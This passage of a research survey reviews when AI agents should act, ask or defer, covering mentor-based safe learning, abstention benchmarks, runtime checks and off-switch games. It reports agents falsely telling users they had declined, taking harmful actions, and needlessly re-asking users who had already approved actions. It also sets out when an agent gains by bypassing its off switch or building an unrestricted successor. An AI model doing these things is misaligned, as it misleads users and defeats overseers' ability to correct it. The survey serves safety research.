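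A car that is waiting for an answer disrupts other people much more in a junction than at the kerb, because it blocks them until the answer arrives. When Waymo later suspended the service, it told the cars to pull over and park, so they moved to a state with a good fallback before they stopped. The company also began giving the cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively. Asking less often can be the safer policy for a system like this.

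### Dangers the agent cannot estimate

The flight example has known probabilities, but an agent that has never tried an action may have no basis for estimating how likely it is to end in disaster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. Trying one does not help, because the agent cannot go back. No learning rule can guarantee a good result here without further assumptions.

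One such assumption is that the agent can ask a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted system, to show what the mentor would do. Theorists then study whether the agent can stay about as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assigns each decision a probability of avoiding catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of these probabilities. Judging an agent by this product is much stricter than limiting its average risk, since an agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of surviving them all. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the answers of a mentor it can ask for help.

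Their first, negative result is that, in general, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of cases is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many groups, so that an answer about one group gives no information about the others. An agent that rarely asks will never have asked about most groups, so it has to guess in those. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over enough steps a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

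The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. In addition, what the mentor did in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, a property called local generalization. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot will probably call for the same treatment. The algorithm then works as follows:

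1. With a small probability, ask the mentor, and give more weight to the candidate policies that predicted the answer.
2. Otherwise, pick a candidate policy at random according to these weights, and see which action it proposes.
3. If the mentor has chosen that action in a sufficiently similar recorded case, take it. If not, ask.

Learning limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking the mentor in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Over *T* decisions, the agent's extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor's shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). If we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent making a million decisions would ask about 100,000 times if *n* is 1, and about 720,000 times if *n*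 is 10.

The 2025 paper extends the guarantee from avoiding disaster to earning high reward. Much of the earlier work judged an agent only on how well it did from wherever it had ended up, so an agent already in "Hell" counted as a success because no action there was better than any other. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent from the same place and compare their total rewards. The agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both tend to zero. The new bound also lowers the number of questions in the ten-dimensional example to about 530,000, still more than half of all decisions.

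### Pessimism

An agent can instead decide when to ask by considering what might go wrong. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

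To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the value that mentor would achieve in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

This design protects against dangers that nobody has described. For any event that has never happened, such as the agent disabling a certain safety system, one of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until that event and gives no reward from then on. Past experience can't rule this model out, because the event hasn't happened yet. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set, the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or hands over.

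Cohen and Hutter prove that, as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause such an event falls to zero. They assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum, and that a program with fixed limits on time and memory could recognise the event. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero, but they give no bound on how many questions this takes.

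The required β can be very close to 1. If the model in which the event is disastrous starts with a probability of one in a million, the theorem gives 99% safety only when β is at least 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter reply that letting the mentor take every action for a period would raise the probability of the true model and so lower the required β.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect more simply in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −*L* is also possible, where *L* is large. After a long run of good rewards, trying something new could improve the agent's rewards only slightly, but the agent believes it might lead to −*L*.

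A mentor takes over at random times, less and less often, and acts for a while so that the agent can learn from it. A mentor also takes over for one step whenever the agent's estimate of the best value it could achieve falls to −1 or below. The agent makes this estimate as if it would never hand over control, so in the terms used earlier, it compares a completion value with a fixed trigger.

If the agent assigns probability *p* to receiving −*L* forever, its estimated value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*. The trigger therefore always operates once *p* reaches 2/(*L* + 1). With *L* = 999, this threshold is a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster.

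The safety guarantee covers any event that a short enough computer program can recognise. If *L* is at least 2^(K+C), where *K* is the length of that program in bits and *C* is a constant, the agent will never cause the event before a mentor does. As in Cohen and Hutter's theorem, nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad. The guarantee assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers possible. It rules out the agent causing a catastrophe only if no mentor would cause it.

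Ebtekar and Cohen also bound how often mentors act. The expected number of learning steps grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3) log *T*. If the agent values each step's reward 10% less than the one before, then under their schedule a mentor would be in control for learning about 19% of the time around the millionth step and about 3% around the billionth. The expected number of safety handovers has a fixed limit however long the agent runs, but this limit grows in proportion to *L*. *L* must double for every extra bit in the description of an event, so the limit quickly becomes too large to be useful when the agent must be protected against more complicated dangers. For a 100-bit description, *L* would have to exceed 10^30.

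### Objections and replies

All of these guarantees are relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent that is nearly as safe may cause one too. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their mentors only need to know one safe action at each moment, which is easier than recognising every dangerous one. But they concede that a mentor has to act from whatever situation the agent has created. A pilot who would never have flown into a storm may not know how to get out of one, so a mentor's good record when working alone is weak evidence of how well it will do after a handover.

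These models also assume that a mentor is available and responds within the same step, however many other agents are asking. The San Francisco outage showed how badly that assumption can fail. Plaut and colleagues accept that a mentor may be absent and suggest that agents might learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as a person does after food poisoning, but their model does not yet cover this.

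Nobody can run the exact versions on realistic problems. The Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable even in principle, and Cohen and Hutter accept intractability in exchange for their result. Both papers suggest using approximations, and Ebtekar and Cohen cite work suggesting that neural networks already approximate the kind of reasoning they need. That is a reason to try the approach, but the proofs would not automatically apply to an approximation. Plaut and colleagues' method is closer to practice, but it has a resource-intensive step and relies on a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. Finding such a measure is an open research problem.

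Caution can also reduce performance. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, but they say their agent can still outperform its mentor. In their example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads pays twice as much, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. They also argue informally that people often overlook patterns that are 99% certain given what they have seen, and that a cautious agent could safely use those patterns.

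This reply works when the agent only needs to use familiar actions better, but not when it needs to achieve results that no mentor could reach. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it would avoid an unprecedented success as well as an unprecedented disaster. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided someone can verify that those mentors are safe.

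They also describe how handing over control to a mentor may come too late. The agent might first build a successor that lacks the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent could be unable to stop the successor.

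## How well current agents judge when to stop

To follow the rules in the earlier sections, an agent must estimate its chance of success and compare that estimate with a suitable threshold, early enough for stopping to help. Suppose the agent should act only if it is at least 75% likely to be right, and its true chance is 65%. It will wrongly act if it estimates that chance at 85%, or if it estimates correctly but uses a threshold of 60%. Even with a good estimate and a good threshold, it may make the comparison too late, for example after it has cancelled the user's old booking and can't restore it.

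Someone who sees only an agent's mistake about when to stop can't tell whether the agent misjudged its chances, used the wrong threshold or checked too late. *Act or Escalate?* proves that an agent that overrates its chances by a constant amount behaves exactly like an accurate agent whose threshold is lower by that amount. The cause matters because the remedies differ. A better estimate takes more information or training, a sentence in the prompt can sometimes change a threshold, and a late check requires reordering the steps.

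### Paired tasks

*AgentAbstain* contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete the first task in each pair but stop on the second, which is a near-copy with one change to the request, the data or the tools. For example, the request may no longer say which patient's record to send, or the calendar may show a meeting at 3 pm when the user said 2 pm. If the task involves an action such as sending an email, the agent passes the second version only if it doesn't take the action and either tells the user about the problem or asks a question. If the task is only to report something, another language model judges the agent's answer.

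An agent that always acts passes only the first version of each pair, and one that always refuses passes only the second, so neither passes both versions of any pair. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability *a* passes both versions with probability *a*(1 − *a*), which is at most 25%.

The study covered 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were among the newest in May 2026. Later models may do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs (59.5%), almost level with Opus 4.7 (59.4%), and the average was 45.7%. Models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined.

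A model's ability to do a task barely predicted whether it would recognise when not to do it. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the first version in 90.5% of pairs and the second in 65.4%. If the two results were independent, it would pass both versions in about 59.2% of pairs, which is nearly its actual score. The kind of problem mattered more, with models passing 67% of pairs in which a necessary tool was missing but only 28% of those in which two pieces of evidence conflicted.

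When models should have stopped, they failed in three ways. In 19.7% of runs they carried on without objecting. In 17.8% they took no harmful action but gave the user no explanation, and in 2.6% they took the harmful action and then told the user they had declined. The benchmark counts a silent stop as a failure because the user can't do anything with it. If silent stops counted as successes, the best score would rise to 74.7%.

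These scores are approximate. Language models wrote the tasks and the simulated environments, although three human annotators each rated 94–98% of a sample as well designed. The judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with the majority of human raters on 196 of 200 answers, but with other models as the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score ranged from 55.1% to 64.2%. Opus 4.7's score rose to 64.1% in different agent software. Over three runs, GPT-5.5's result changed on 16% of the tasks it should have declined, though its overall score moved by only 2.5 points.

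Nobody has measured how people would do on the same pairs, which is a harder problem. In some of the "should stop" versions, a sensible assistant might make a reasonable guess and carry on.

### Poor discrimination or a lean towards acting

A model that rarely stops when it should may be unable to recognise the problem cases, or it may recognise them and act anyway. *AgentAbstain* separates these with two measures from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of should-stop tasks on which the model abstains, and *F* the share of should-act tasks on which it abstains. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

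d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ [ z(*H*) + z(*F*) ]

The first measure, d′, is zero if the model abstains equally often on both kinds of task, and rises as the model tells them apart better. The second, c, is positive if the model leans towards acting and negative if it leans towards stopping.

Models differed both in how well they told the tasks apart (d′) and in how far they leaned towards acting. GPT-4o had the lowest d′, 0.99, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest, 2.06. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had similar d′ values, 1.78 and 1.73, but GPT-5.5 leaned towards acting (0.47) while Opus 4.7 was almost neutral (0.01). DeepSeek V4 Pro was hardly better than the older V3.2 at telling the tasks apart, and it leaned further towards acting, as would be expected from training that rewards action.

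*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) offers some support for that explanation. After reinforcement learning, a small agent completed 96.0% of web-search tasks, up from 50.7%, but the share it got fully right stayed far lower. The training also improved partial correctness, so the agent learned something besides answering more often.

The measure d′ reflects how well the agent's estimates rank tasks. The other measure, c, combines the threshold with any constant overconfidence, because the two have the same effect on behaviour.

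The researchers also added a cautious instruction to three models' prompts, telling them to check that the request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it was not. The table compares the results. Its baseline figures differ slightly from the main results because of how the calculation excludes failed runs.

| Model and prompt | Right when it should act | Right when it should stop | Both | d′ | c |
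|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, original | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, cautious | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 1.90 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, original | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, cautious | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, original | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, cautious | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 1.77 | −0.65 |

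Adding a one-paragraph instruction moved Gemini 3 Flash from near the bottom of the ranking to above the best original score. Much of that model's failure was therefore a bias towards acting. The same instruction only made Opus 4.7 refuse more often, including on tasks it should have done. These results probably overstate how well the method works, since the researchers wrote the instruction knowing which kinds of problem the benchmark contains. A milder sentence, written as if by someone who did not know the benchmark, raised Gemini 3 Flash to 55.6%.

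A neutral c is not always the right one, because the best value depends on how common problem cases are and what each mistake costs. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, it is

c = (1/d′) × ln [ (share of should-act tasks × cost of a needless stop) / (share of should-stop tasks × cost of a wrong action) ].

In the benchmark, half the tasks are should-stop tasks, so the best c is zero if both mistakes are equally bad. If only one task in ten had a problem, the best c for a model with Opus 4.7's d′ would be about 1.3, a much stronger bias towards acting than any tested model showed. If a wrong action were also ten times as bad as a needless stop, the best c would be close to zero again. The benchmark doesn't specify how bad each kind of mistake is, so it can show that two models have different thresholds but not which threshold suits a particular job.

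### Thresholds that nobody chose

*Act or Escalate?* measures thresholds more directly by telling the model how accurate it is likely to be. The study uses records of real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. The model reads a case and a relevant statistic, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. It predicts the decision, then either acts on the prediction or escalates to a person. The model escalates less often as the stated accuracy rises. The researchers fitted a straight line to this relationship and took the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

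The thresholds for eight models ranged from about 53% to over 100%. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio at which each threshold would be correct under Chow's rule.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Acts as if an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times a review |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
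| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No ratio is high enough |

Nobody had told the models how to weigh the harm of an error against the burden of a review, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, without changing the prompt, would get an agent that accepts far more risk. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one and the larger GPT-5 model was less so. The thresholds are approximate because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, and a threshold over 100% comes from extending the line past any possible accuracy.

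The researchers estimated how accurate each model believed it was by comparing how often it escalated with and without being told an accuracy figure. If a model escalated 30% of cases without a figure, and also 30% when told it was 85% accurate, they inferred that it put its own accuracy at 85%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

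GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but on particular kinds of case its estimate was as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high. The inference also assumes that removing the statement changes only the model's estimate. If a model becomes more cautious because it has no figure to rely on, the method will record this as low confidence.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* rates 15 agents on two benchmarks using twelve measures, including calibration. It reports that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in overall reliability.

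### Correcting the threshold without correcting the estimate

*Act or Escalate?* then told two models that a wrong answer is 4 times as bad as escalating, so they should act only when their answer is more than 75% likely to be right. It checked whether the models followed this rule in each case.

| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy statement only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
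| Plus the stated cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Plus more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Plus both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither more reasoning nor a stated cost helped Qwen3.5-9B much alone. More reasoning alone improved its predictions but made it escalate less, so it acted too often. With both, it could work out what the cost implied. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, versus 250 for the others, so small differences between them mean little.

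Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written examples of taking the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost of an error, and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice in almost every test, including all the tests on film preferences, a subject left out of its training.

This success depended on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without that figure, the model was right in about 84% of cases. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

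Even the 84% figure overstates how well the model decides. The tests used six cost ratios, from 2 to 50. The threshold for acting is 50% at a ratio of 2 and 98% at a ratio of 50, so any accuracy figure the model invents between those thresholds leads it to act at the lowest ratio and to escalate, usually correctly, at the highest. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75% and the model's real accuracy matters most, it made the right choice only 48–68% of the time. Training had taught it a correct threshold rule but not how to estimate its own accuracy.

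### Problems the agent saw, missed or found too late

Some of the problems in *AgentAbstain* appear only after the agent uses a tool, for example when a file turns out to be under a legal hold. *AgentAbstain* identifies when the problem became visible in 1,637 runs of this kind. In 74% of the failed runs, the agent had already received the evidence and carried on. In 23% it never came across the evidence, and in 3% it took the harmful action before the evidence could have appeared. These percentages are approximate because a language model identified many of the points at which the problem became visible.

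The paper concludes that the failures are mostly of compliance, not awareness. This goes further than the evidence supports, because a model can receive a piece of evidence without grasping what it means. The models made a bad estimate in one task, where location records placed a person at two points 7 km apart within ten minutes, supposedly on foot. None of the models examined pointed out that this was impossible, and some relied on a verification tool that checked only the times. In another task, GPT-5.4 noted that a document was confidential and embargoed but analysed it anyway, which looks much more like a wrong threshold than a bad estimate.

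Late checks caused more trouble when the request itself contained the problem. In one task, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and book a new one, but the requirements for the new flight contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before mentioning the contradiction. It was already in the request, so they could have raised it while the user still had a flight.

A limit that blocks a harmful action can also hide that the agent checked too late or not at all. Three models tried to send $5 million from a personal account on request, and failed only because the simulated account held less than $5,000. A benchmark that measured only whether money had moved would have counted this as safe behaviour.

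Luo, Wen and Wang study delay directly in *Agentic Abstention* (2026). According to *AgentAbstain*, they adapt existing web-shopping, computer-terminal and question-answering tasks so that some become impossible, because of either the request or something missing from the environment. They measure whether an agent stops and how quickly. Measuring speed makes sense when each further step does more harm or uses more resources, as in Shiryaev's change-detection problem. A pass-or-fail score would be the same for an agent that stops at once and one that spends twenty more steps searching for a product that does not exist.

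### Choosing what to check

An agent with limited time or tool calls has to decide which checks to make. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works out when one more check is worth its cost for an agent relying on something it has stored from earlier work. Suppose a stored fact has a 20% chance of being false, a check gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the check costs a tenth as much as abstaining. In the paper's model the agent should

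- act without checking if acting on a false fact is less than 2 times as bad as abstaining
- check first if it is between 2 and 32 times as bad, and act only if the check confirms the fact
- abstain without checking if it is more than 32 times as bad.

Checking stops being worthwhile at very high stakes because even a reassuring result leaves a 2.7% chance that the fact is false. If the check were never wrong, checking would remain worthwhile however high the stakes.

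Agents do not seem to allocate their checks this way. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents could inspect only two records before making a decision based on inherited notes. They inspected the records behind a constraint in about 20% of episodes when the notes stated it as settled, and in about 70% when that statement was removed. Once the constraint was out of date, agents that chose their own checks still followed it in about 75% of episodes. Such an agent may have a sensible threshold, but it never gets the evidence that would lower its estimate.

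*Safe Under Budget?* examines a related failure in a web agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model. With too few checks available, the agent sometimes completed actions on simulated websites without the evidence it needed. The effect was clearest when the budget allowed some of the safety-relevant checks but not all of them. The researchers added a gate that requires the necessary evidence before any action with side effects. This reduced unsafe completions, but the agent abstained more often when its budget was tight. Some of that abstention may be correct, since an agent that can't run a check still has to decide whether acting without it is better than not acting. The study tested one small model on simulated sites, so it provides limited evidence about larger agents.

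### Scoring that rewards proceeding, and checks outside the model

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue in *Designing for Doubt* that developers create part of the problem by judging agents on completed tasks. If a wrong action and a justified pause both score zero, Chow's threshold falls to zero, and an agent that maximises its score should always guess. They cite research showing that graders of web agents scored an agent that abstained the same as one that leaked a user's credit card details. They also suggest that training on human ratings favours confident answers, although their experiment does not test the effect of training.

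The proposed remedy is a program that checks each tool call before it runs. It stops the call if required details are missing, if it can't confirm the state of the system, or if a separate model finds that the user has not approved the action. The planning model can't override the first two checks by arguing, and the separate model has no access to its reasoning.

The test covered seven models in 144 simulated scenarios involving personnel records and computer servers. In 120 hazardous scenarios the agent should have paused, and in the other 24 the user had already clearly approved the action. Each cell of the table gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent paused, followed by the share of approved actions it carried out.

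| Model | Original prompt | Prompt asking for care | Prompt and runtime checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

When prompted to be careful, GPT-4o carried out only 1 of the 24 approved actions because it kept asking users to confirm what they had already confirmed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on both counts with the same prompt. As with the cautious instruction in *AgentAbstain*, the effect of a prompt depends on the model's initial threshold.

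Runtime checks mainly address timing, since they run just before an action, when the agent can still stop. They do not improve the agent's estimate of whether the action is wise. They also cover only the conditions someone has written for each tool, and writing these is manageable for a payroll system but much harder for an agent with hundreds of tools.

The study probably overstates both the original problem and the benefit of the checks. The original prompt told agents to "Proceed with requests efficiently. Do not delay", so part of the bias towards proceeding came from the instructions. The version with runtime checks also added an instruction not to ask again once the user had approved an action. That instruction addresses the fault that made GPT-4o so unhelpful, and the researchers did not test it without the checks.

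## When an agent gains by letting a person stop it

A runtime check can stop an agent only if the agent can't get around it. An agent that can run code and change settings may be able to disable whatever would stop it. Almost any goal seems to give it a reason to do so, since it can't achieve anything while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes conditions under which an agent expects a better result if it leaves its off switch alone and lets a person decide whether to use it.

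### The off-switch game

The agent is considering one action, which is worth *U* to a person. The person knows *U*, but the agent has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The agent's goal is to get the best outcome for the person. It can

- act at once and bypass the person, which is worth E[*U*]
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the agent off.

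A rational person who knows *U* allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the agent off when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], while the better of the other two options is worth max(E[*U*], 0). Waiting can't be worse, because max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks *U* could be positive or negative.

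Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. If the agent waits, the person allows the action in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The difference of 2.0 is the expected loss that the person prevents, 0.4 × 5. It is an option value, like the gain from running tests before finishing a task, except that the information comes from the person.

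The agent gains by waiting only if the person's choice depends on *U*. If a faulty switch turned the agent off at random half the time, waiting would be worth ½ × 0.4 = 0.2, and the agent would do better to bypass the switch and get 0.4. An agent that models the person as a random event has the same incentive to bypass the switch, even when the person is careful and does respond to *U*.

### How often the person can be wrong

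Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, waiting is then worth

2.4 × (1 − *e*) − 2.0 × *e* = 2.4 − 4.4*e*.

This is more than 0.4 when *e* is below about 45%, so the agent gains by deferring even to someone whose judgment is only slightly better than a coin toss. In the next table, the payoffs stay at +4 and −5, but the probability the agent assigns to the good outcome varies.

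| Agent's probability of +4 | Acting at once | Waiting for a person who is never wrong | Waiting pays if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 45% |
| 0.80 | 2.20 | 3.20 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1% |

A confident agent therefore defers only to a very reliable person, whether or not its confidence is justified. Suppose the agent believes the good outcome has a probability of 0.95, the true probability is 0.60, and the person errs 10% of the time. The agent estimates that acting is worth 3.55 and waiting 3.40, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 0.40 and waiting 1.96.

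The person may also be more prone to one kind of mistake than the other. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the agent's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the person's reliability in each case. The agent does better to act than to wait when

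P(good) × P(person stops a good action) × average gain

is greater than

P(bad) × P(person stops a bad action) × average loss.

The first product is what the agent loses to mistaken stops, and the second is the harm that correct stops prevent. (The inequality printed in the paper contains a slip that would make acting never preferable. This version follows from the paper's set-up.)

Suppose an agent is 95% confident that its action is good, and its supervisor stops every bad action but also 10% of good ones. Mistaken stops lower the agent's expected payoff by 0.38 and correct stops raise it by 0.25, so the agent does better to bypass this supervisor. If the supervisor instead never stops a good action but misses half of the bad ones, deferring raises the expected payoff by about 0.13, so the agent waits. A confident agent therefore has more reason to avoid an overcautious supervisor than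 an inattentive one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the agent's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*.

Here *C* is the probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess, and *S* is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with *U*. The first term is what the agent gains because the person's choices depend on *U*, and the second is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random. If the person is never wrong and *U* has a mean of 1, waiting gains the agent 0.40 when the standard deviation is 2, 0.08 when it is 1, and 0.004 when it is 0.5.

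An agent is sometimes right to defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's judgment is poor.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, an agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had about the person's preferences. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Developers therefore can't fix overconfidence by making an agent as uncertain as possible.

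### Deference that fades as the agent learns

The off-switch game has only one round, but an agent that works with someone for months can learn what they want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study an agent that receives an order at each step, decides whether to follow it, and learns about the person's preferences from all the orders so far. They prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the person never gives a wrong order. Otherwise the agent gets better results for the person by acting on its own estimate of what they want. In simulations, the agent obeyed less as this estimate improved, until it followed only the optimal orders.

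Uncertainty about what a person wants gives an agent only a temporary reason to defer. This objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Once the agent has learned all it can about what the person wants, it can learn little more from the person's decision, so it has little reason to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that if an agent has other sources of information, it may gain by disabling the switch, consulting those sources and deciding for itself.

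The original example shows how this can happen. Waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 1.96. Suppose the agent can instead read the person's old messages, which reveal whether the action is good or bad with 95% reliability. Relying on the messages is worth 2.18. If they indicate that the action is good, its probability of being good rises from 60% to about 97%. The agent would then wait only for a person who errs less than about 4% of the time, so it acts without asking this one. If the messages indicate that the action is bad, the agent switches itself off, also without asking.

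One reply is that some uncertainty may never go away. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an agent can't always identify a person's goal from their actions, even if they act perfectly rationally, because the same action may be best for different goals. But an agent that remains uncertain after reading the messages will bypass the person if it trusts its own estimate more than the person's judgment.

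A stronger reply is that an agent that knows what a person wants does not need an off switch. This is correct within the game, where agent and person share the same payoff, but it assumes that the agent's list of possible preferences includes the person's real ones. If it does not, more evidence can make the agent confident in whichever wrong option on the list fits best.

### Errors in the agent's model

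Suppose an agent books couriers and assumes that its user cares only about speed and price. The user tells it to book a slower, more expensive courier because that courier handles confidential documents better. No trade-off between speed and price can justify this choice, so the agent treats the instruction as a mistake and books a different courier.

Milli and colleagues find that an agent obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant considerations. They therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model. They also propose a way to detect omissions when an agent estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the preferences that make the orders so far most probable. Such an agent should follow almost any first order, so if it is inclined to reject one, its model is probably missing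 something and it should be more obedient.

This test would not catch every error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the agent's code may contain a single wrong sign. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent learns what a person wants by observing them. In the example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The agent does not know which value the risky action has, so it is uncertain in the way that work on the off-switch game recommends. But there is a 10% chance that the agent has a sign error that turns −50 into +54.

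The faulty agent expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever the person tells it, so it ignores an order to shut down. The loss of 50 in 5% of cases reduces the average result by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. The agent is uncertain which of two values applies, but this does not help because it does not consider that the values themselves might be wrong.

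If the agent's code instead forces it to obey a shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys. The average result is then 0.9. This works only if the agent can't avoid situations where the shutdown button works. Designs that do not rely on uncertainty must also address this weakness.

The theorems about deference assume that the agent's beliefs about the person's preferences are correct given the evidence. Carey argues that developers would have to make the agent uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. A shutdown button is supposed to work even when the developers have made a mistake, including one in how they represented the agent's uncertainty.

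### When each side knows something the other does not

The person in the off-switch game knows exactly what the agent's action is worth, but real supervisors often do not. Nalisnick adds in *The Off-Switch Problem* that it may be hard to ensure that an agent carries out the action it showed the person.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, prove that an agent may do better by not giving a person the chance to switch it off, even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome. In their main example, a user asks an agent to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The table gives the value of running it.

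| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which code the agent has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the user stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the user lets it run. The average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

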